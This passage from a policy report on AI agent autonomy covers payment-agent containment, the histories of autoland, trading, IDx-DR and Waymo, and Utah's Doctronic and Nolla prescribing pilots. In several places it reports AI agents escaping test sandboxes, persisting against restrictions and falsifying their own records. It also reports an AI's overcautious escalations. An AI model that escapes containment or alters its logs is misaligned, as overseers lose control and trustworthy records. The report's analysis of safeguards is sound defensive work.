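OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. With losses capped at $100,000 a day, a delay like that could cost the hospital $800,000. Anthropic's earliest breach went unseen for three months, and a delay that long could cost about $9 million. The cap must also cover all the hospital's agents together. If 700 agents each had their own limit of $100,000, they could lose $70 million in a day.

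Approval has to reach the agent through a channel that other agents can't write to. Any agent could post "GO" on the July message board. A clerk at the hospital could confirm a new payee in the bank's own system, using a login that no agent holds. Regulators may set the amount above which a payment needs such approval.

Isolation needs testing because instructions and configuration files can be wrong. Anthropic's staff believed their test machines were offline, but the machines had an open connection. Before each launch, the hospital can try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's computer. This takes seconds and would catch a connection that open, but not a hidden flaw of the kind OpenAI's agents found.

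Some harm cannot be undone. A bank can return a payment and a company can replace a stolen password, but a hospital cannot make stolen patient records private again, so it has to rely on keeping the agent away from them. In their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues say that ways to undo actions are especially critical when agents work without human review. They also recommend that an agent meet set reliability thresholds before it leaves testing, with higher thresholds for work that involves money.

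### Whether capability widens the gap

Some researchers expect containment to fall further behind as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent escapes. Some evidence supports this view. Astra completed out-of-scope attacks far more often than Sol in the British simulation. According to OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model, earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's agents still found ways out after a summer of repairs.

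The opposing view is that narrow permissions can contain an agent now, as long as its task is bounded. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, concluding that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever. It adds that no single control is fully robust, so each aim needs several independent controls.

Which view is right depends largely on how much the agent can access. OpenAI's agents could write and run programs on general-purpose computers, and they shared a large, complicated piece of software with hundreds of others. A more capable agent finds more flaws in an environment like that. The payment agent only needs to send the bank a form with three fields. If the bank's software checks those fields properly, a better model has little more to exploit than a worse one. The program that does the checking is small, and engineers can inspect it or even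 prove it correct. The second view seems right for tasks like this.

But narrow permissions are hard to maintain, because each extra permission makes an agent more useful. OpenAI had let its sandboxed agents install software packages because some of their work required it, and the agents got out through the service that provided the packages. A hospital could face the same choice if its payment agent keeps stopping at unreadable delivery notes and someone suggests giving it access to the storekeeper's email.

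Some jobs can't be narrowed at all. An agent that maintains the hospital's computers has to install software, change settings and restart machines, the same powers an intruder would want. With that agent, the hospital relies on the model to behave well and on monitors to catch misconduct in time, and both failed in July.

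## How earlier autonomous machines won permission to operate

Regulators, airlines and doctors have let machines act alone before, though never with as much freedom as an agent that maintains a hospital's computers would have. The table lists four cases in the order the machines came into use.

| Machine | What it did first | What opened the gate | Who bore the losses | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
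| Automatic landing | Landed on equipped runways while pilots watched | A target ten times safer than pilots, met with triplicated equipment | The airline | Over 25 years from first research to regular landings in fog |
| Automated trading | Routed small share orders | Nothing in advance; regulators added limits after accidents | The trading firm | In use from 1976, with automatic order limits compulsory from 2011 |
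| Eye test for diabetics | Made one screening decision | A trial with 900 patients | The maker | 8 years from the company's founding |
| Driverless taxis | Carried passengers in parts of a few cities | Staged testing, permits and insurance | The operator | 11 years to public rides in Phoenix, 14 to paid ones in San Francisco |

### Automatic landing

Britain set up its Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 to land aircraft safely in fog. In 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, and by the early 1970s airlines were landing this way in thick fog.

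The British regulator wanted no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, compared with about one in a million for pilots landing by hand. By the rule of three, proving this directly would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so the Trident's engineers gave it three separate control channels, any two of which could outvote the third. If each channel fails on one landing in 10,000, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three landings in 100 million. That meets the target, and engineers can test a single channel well enough to support a claim of one in 10,000. It is reasonable to assume independence for parts that wear out, but less so for a design fault that all three channels share.

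Permission to land aircraft automatically came with conditions, an early form of operational design domain. The runway must have precise radio guidance, the wind must be within limits, and the crew must have the right training. If equipment fails above a set height, the crew climbs away and either tries again or diverts. If it fails below that height, the remaining autopilot channels finish the landing.

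The captain stayed in command throughout, and the airline stayed liable to its passengers. It took until 2020 for the US aviation regulator to certify a system, Garmin's Autoland, that chooses an airport and lands a light aircraft without a pilot's help. Autoland is for emergencies such as a pilot's collapse, when the alternative is probably a crash.

### Automated trading

Trading programs needed no such approval. The New York Stock Exchange began routing small orders electronically in 1976, and by 2010 programs were making many trades without a person approving each one. Each firm tested its own software and covered the losses from its own mistakes.

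On 6 May 2010, one investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest that afternoon. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Researchers still dispute how much the program contributed to what became known as the flash crash.

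Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. From June 2010 they paused trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this circuit breaker with a moving price band outside which shares cannot trade. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders above preset financial limits before the orders reach an exchange.

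That rule was already in force in late July 2012, when Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began installing new software on its eight servers and missed one. The software went live on 1 August, and old code on the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, a rival merged with it the next year, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

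Finance therefore let programs act first and restricted them later. People tolerated this partly because the firm that made a mistake usually paid for it, and exchanges could cancel some of the trades. The hospital's $100,000 cap could fail as Knight's unconnected limit did, because it protects the hospital only if the bank actually refuses larger payments.

### The eye test that needs no doctor

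In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the result. The device looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, whose eyes are photographed with one model of camera. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

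The pivotal trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The people who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from better photographs and retinal scans. To meet thresholds set before the trial, the device had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of the others (specificity). Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be under the threshold. The device could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

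The FDA accepted a machine that wrongly clears about one in eight patients who have the disease. That seems reasonable, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a patient who returns a year later has another chance to be diagnosed. Eye doctors also miss cases. In earlier studies that used a comparable answer key, eye doctors found between about a third and three quarters of cases. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so their alternative to the machine was no test at all.

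IDx accepted liability for its device's errors when clinics used it as authorised, and carried malpractice insurance. It reasoned that a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs shouldn't be held responsible for the device's reading of them. An insurer can price that promise when the software doesn't change and gives one of two answers. Pricing it for an agent that gives open-ended advice would be much harder.

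### Driverless taxis: permission by stages

In 2009, Google started the driverless car project that later became Waymo. In California, companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to carry the public. *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018) reported that Waymo had reached the second stage. Waymo waited almost five more years for permission to charge for driverless rides. By June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, 36 companies could test with a driver and six without, and only three had ever received a permit for driverless service.

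The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that two agencies share the decision over whether Waymo may operate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and Waymo must tell it what conditions they are designed for. The commission regulates the passenger service and requires insurance. The DMV must first approve any expansion of the permitted area, which grew from San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county in 2023 to parts of Los Angeles in 2024, San José in 2025 and much more of the state in 2026. San Diego's transit agency objected to the latest expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its trolleys and that taxi drivers would lose work. The commission's staff ruled that these were objections to settled policy and outside their review, so local opposition wasn't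 a formal gate.

Waymo expanded to freeways last, in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

In April 2026 the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and that the company must prepare a safety case. The mileage alone proves little because, by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash is consistent with up to 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. The permit therefore depends much more on the safety case and the small scale of early service than on statistics.

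Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff, though the car still does the driving. This backup failed in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. So many cars requested help at once that staff couldn't keep up, and stopped cars blocked streets. This was a common-mode failure, because the same power cut created the problem and overloaded the people meant to solve it. The new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, but a hospital with thousands of agents and a few clerks on call should still expect the same kind of queue.

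### What the crash record covers

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about that far without a death to demonstrate its safety. However, Waymo cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, in which other vehicles hit them. When California first let Waymo charge for driverless rides, in August 2023, the company had driven less than 3% of that distance, so most of the evidence came after the permission.

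| Source | Miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (95% interval 39% to 99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that a person would report to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

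Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, published the first of these as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Even the latest figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we account only for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

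*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a more independent check because it was written by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless car companies had to report minor crashes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

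*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers.

Companies other than Waymo haven't published their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that files federal crash reports, compares only the mix of crash types, not crash rates. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271.3 million miles can't show that the cars are safe there.

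### How companies lost permission

In August 2023 California let Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The state's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

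Waymo has lost permission to drive only on freeways. Its cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), and in June the company recalled 3,871 of them. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it had stopped freeway rides in May and resumed them in July. On 5 November three cars drove into another closure, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere, but its cars still serve ordinary streets.

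None of these construction-zone incidents injured anyone, and a better crash average wouldn't have helped Waymo, because the DMV was looking at one repeated failure and a repair that hadn't worked. A late-2025 software update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights raised the same doubt about whether the company's repairs work. Most of the violations under investigation happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

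### What recurs

Three of the four machines started under narrow conditions, and regulators could compare them with people. Trading programs started with neither narrow conditions nor a human comparison, and regulators added limits after losses. In all four cases, people could tell fairly soon whether the machine had worked: the aircraft landed, the firm lost money, the reading centre disagreed or the car crashed. The verification gap was therefore small from the start. Containment, through permitted conditions or automatic limits, then provided much of the assurance that failure statistics could not yet provide. If agents follow the same path, they'll first act alone where errors show up quickly and someone has capped the damage, well before anyone has proved a very low failure rate. The pattern is only suggestive, because all four machines were successes and the ones that regulators turned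 away are harder to study.

Incident reports let regulators keep basing permission to operate on actual conduct. Trading records let the SEC reconstruct Knight's 45 minutes of trading almost order by order. Cruise lost its permits partly because the DMV no longer trusted the company's reports. An agent's logs could be more detailed than either company's records, but regulators could rely on them only if the agent can't edit them. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records.

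Each machine also had a fallback. A pilot can climb away, an exchange can pause trading, and the eye test can return no result. But Cruise's car did some of its worst harm during its safe stop, because it hadn't detected the person underneath it. Designers have to check that a fallback is safe in the situations that trigger it.

### Where agents differ

A language-model agent is harder to confine to known conditions than earlier autonomous machines. An airline can measure wind and visibility before allowing an automatic landing. A hospital can restrict its payment agent to known suppliers and ordinary amounts, but an invoice may still contain any text. Unlike the weather, that text can be written to exploit the agent's weaknesses, and a thief can keep rewriting it until the agent obeys. Driverless cars also take some instructions from strangers, such as a police officer's hand signals, and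 even those are difficult to handle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of Waymo's two November recalls concerned this problem.

The FDA authorised an unchanging version of the eye test, but AI agents change often. Even with Waymo, regulators were unsure whether software updates had corrected particular faults.

Agents have a large advantage in testing. The eye trial had to recruit 900 patients, while a hospital can run a new version of its payment agent on 15,000 old invoices overnight and replay every past failure. Waymo uses simulation too, but simulating a street is much harder than reproducing an invoice. However, every copy of a system shares the same faults. When Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over flooded roads in 2026, regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo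 recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). One update can repair a whole fleet, but until it is installed, every copy can make the same mistake at the same time.

The payment agent can also stop more safely than a car or an aircraft, since holding an invoice until morning usually harms nobody. An insulin agent lacks this advantage because withholding a dose can kill the patient.

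## Medicine: prescribing pilots and clinical agents

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, that allows its AI to renew prescriptions a doctor has already written. This is the state's first test of an AI that prescribes, and the task is much safer than insulin dosing. The contract plans to give the AI autonomy in stages.

### What Doctronic's AI may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription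 refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also removed all injectable drugs, so the list contains no insulin.

A patient first verifies their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

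These limits make the AI fairly easy to contain, because it mostly chooses between renewing a listed drug and handing the request to a person. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

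### How review shrinks

Under the signed agreement, Utah-licensed doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare and HLTH (2026) describe it as a review of a 10% sample, which would leave the renewals of about 900 of those 1,000 patients unreviewed. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the AI would work alone on a class of drugs once doctors had reviewed 250 prescriptions in that class. Under both the agreement and the state's April 2026 description, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it.

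The state has since lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if each counts as a group, the whole list needs at least 2,250 prescriptions. Pavelle says many patients come back for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

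The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold, so readers cannot tell in advance what result would justify the second phase.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

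| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, but neither doctor approved | 2 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed that it should | 19 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

Without review, about two in every 100 requests would have ended with the AI issuing a renewal that neither doctor was ready to approve. Those patients wouldn't necessarily have come to harm. In the early reports, Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as none, minor, or minor to moderate.

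The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended, which makes automation bias more likely. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask a patient on a blood thinner about bleeding, neither doctor would know there was a reason to disagree.

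The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, presents the results more favorably, stating that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is a good reason not to expect 100% agreement, but agreement with doctors does not measure patient outcomes. The slides also say that the state has started an independent evaluation, which should carry more weight than the company's own reviews.

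Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more of the nine requests in 100 that it escalated too cautiously. That would help patients who now wait for a doctor, but it would also change the system that the first 250 cases were meant to test. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the Office as calling overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

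Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and the Office has to decide on any extension. There is no public evidence yet from renewals that the AI issued alone.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient, because the dose may need to change, the patient may have developed a side effect, or the drug may no longer work.

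The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They noted that the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

The reply is convincing for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians raised the same problem, writing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. A patient asking for a refill may have a worsening condition that only a follow-up examination would reveal.

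### What the AI can't see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up part of this criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), asking whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A health record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder that makes some antidepressants risky, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

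The memo's main defence of the pilot is that ordinary care often lacks this information too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy practices may approve requests with little individual review. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the pilot could help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

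But the memo concedes that these comparisons aren't conclusive. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The Office still chose a lenient rule. On the first or second visit, Doctronic must ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and must record the reason if they decline.

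Part of the reasoning behind the soft rule is weak. The memo argues that full records would add little because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo calls kidney tests relevant. The memo also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, a first supply of only 30 days and a doctor's visit around day 90. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

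The Office has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug. A single level of autonomy for 190 drugs was probably too coarse from the start, because a mistaken refill can kill if the drug is a blood thinner but rarely matters if it is an allergy tablet.

### What 1,250 patients can show

If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients also came to no serious harm, the limit would fall to 0.24%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 patients a month could still seriously harm 24 of them. The true rate may well be much lower, but the pilot is too small to show it.

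Those limits also depend on someone noticing every injury. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of. But a patient who has a serious bleed after a renewal will go to a hospital, which may never connect the bleed with Doctronic or tell the company. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, which is reassuring, but following up every patient would give stronger evidence.

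Sampling in the third phase is weaker still. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, ten of them are wrong, and doctors read a random 5%. The chance that they read at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Reading 10% raises it to 65%. The doctor then has to recognise the error from the information the AI collected. Sampling can reveal that the system has got much worse, but it will rarely catch an individual mistake in time to help the patient. Doctors would do better to read every blood thinner renewal and very few allergy tablet renewals.

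### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's goes furthest, since its AI may write first-time prescriptions. The AI scores the severity of a patient's acne using photographs from five angles and chooses a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes stricter terms than Doctronic's.

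| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new and repeat acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Doctors approve every case in advance; originally 250 patients | Two doctors approve every case in advance; 100 patients |
| Second phase | Doctors review every case afterwards; 1,000 patients | Doctors review every case afterwards; 400 patients |
| Third phase | Doctors review 5–10% a month | Doctors review at least 10% |
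| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | At least 95% |
| Missed hard stops allowed | No figure in the signed agreement | None |

A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI hand over a patient it must not treat, such as someone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Doctronic's 91% agreement with first reviewers would fail Nolla's test, but its 97% figure would pass.

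With 100 patients, the 95% threshold is a reasonable filter. An AI that doctors agreed with 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of passing. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of exactly 95% would pass only about 62% of the time, so a good system might need a second attempt.

Passing the rule on hard stops is limited evidence that the AI will catch them reliably. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. Nolla can cheaply fix much of this by running thousands of invented patients through the rules, but that won't show how often real patients fail to mention that they are pregnant.

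Utah allows new prescriptions through Nolla because the possible harm is limited. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, called acne comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A bad reaction to an acne cream usually ends when the patient stops using it. Nolla can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The Office's stated policy is to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

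The other two October pilots also avoid acute illness. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness drafts pelvic floor exercises, which physical therapists review in the initial phase. If a severe adverse event occurs in one of the pilots that start new treatment, it must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors go back to being in charge of every case.

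### Who pays when a renewal goes wrong

Utah's agreements suspend some professional rules but leave patients free to sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The state requires companies in its prescribing pilots to buy such coverage or self-insure, and each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor.

But according to the May memo, Doctronic's own terms of service included a clause stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and another limiting each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now forbids companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

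Michelle Mello of Stanford argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Doctronic's contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, but that agreement doesn't stop injured patients from suing them. In the later phases, a doctor could be sued over a renewal they had never read.

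Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, which leaves little room for error. If one serious injury costs $500,000 in compensation, $4 covers the expected cost only when such injuries happen less than once in 125,000 renewals, even if the company has no other expenses. Showing a rate that low from the record alone would take 375,000 renewals with no serious injuries. An insurer covering Doctronic now must rely on the narrow drug list and the doctors' reviews, or guess. IDx had a completed trial to support the similar promise it made for its eye test.

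### Trials that followed patients

Utah's pilots mainly measure whether doctors agree with the AI. Before launch, Doctronic similarly claimed that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, in a study co-written by the company's founders. Fewer trials have measured whether patients do better.

The largest recent trial is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening study that published its final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Doctors later found cancers between screening rounds in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group fared no worse by its preset margin,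 and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence for going from two readers to one on most mammograms, though the trial didn't test screening without a radiologist.

In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics, where an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so a real reduction in errors can be hard to see in outcomes. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

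Therabot, a mental health chatbot, talked with patients directly. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave it to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen more than twice as far in the Therabot group. But researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, and the people on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the chatbot, which may have affected the comparison.

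Some of the better evidence for letting software act comes from insulin dosing. Nayak and colleagues (2023) gave half of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin according to their clinicians' instructions. The typical patient with the assistant reached a suitable dose in 15 days, while the typical patient without it hadn't done so after eight weeks. The trial was very small, but automatic pumps have a longer record. In 2016 the FDA approved a Medtronic pump that adjusts background insulin every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. The main study followed 124 people for three months, and none had an episode of low blood sugar severe enough to need another person's help.

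By the rule of three, that record couldn't exclude a rate as high as about 2.4% over three months. The pump was still a reasonable risk because the sensor reveals a bad dose quickly, the software limits what the pump can deliver, and the wearer can take over. A doctor can also set limits for each patient, which partly solves the problem that no single cap on insulin suits everyone. A language-model agent that chose doses from a hospital patient's notes would have none of these safeguards unless someone built them in.

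### ADVOCATE and heart failure

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is trying to build an agent for a more serious disease through its ADVOCATE programme. The agent would help manage heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. It would talk to patients between appointments and adjust parts of their care. A separate supervisory agent would monitor it for unsafe behaviour, and independent evaluators would test both.

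Heart failure suits this approach better than most serious illnesses. Patients can weigh themselves and take their blood pressure every morning, and a sudden gain in weight often means fluid is building up. An agent can therefore learn within days whether a change in treatment worked. But heart failure drugs can damage the kidneys or disturb the heart's rhythm, so the agent also needs blood test results.

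The supervisory agent could share the first agent's blind spots, so the evaluators will need to measure how often the two miss the same danger. Fixed dose limits would also help.

ADVOCATE has a 39-month plan that leads towards FDA authorisation. ARPA-H chose the teams in 2026, so the plan should end in 2029 or early 2030. Even if everything goes well, hospitals are unlikely to have an authorised heart failure agent much before then.

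### The FDA's position

The Utah pilots are going ahead without clear federal approval. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. In January the agency had declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

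That position is hard to reconcile with the usual rules for medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Software that makes the decision for a patient doesn't obviously fit the exemption. Lowell Schiller, formerly the FDA's chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually demand authorisation.

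Holland & Knight point out that Utah can't waive the federal requirement for a prescription or the FDA's authority over devices. Keeping a licensed doctor's name on each renewal may help meet the prescription requirement, though no court has decided whether a doctor who never sees the case is enough. A company can accept that uncertainty in one state's pilot, but a hospital chain would be rash to reorganise its pharmacies before the FDA has taken a position.

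Utah's slides for the medical board suggest several lasting arrangements. One would treat the AI somewhat like a new doctor. It would undergo an FDA assessment in place of medical school, complete a "digital residency" under state supervision and remain subject to discipline by the licensing agency. Another would rely on structured clinical trials. Either would give other states a more durable model than a one-year exemption.

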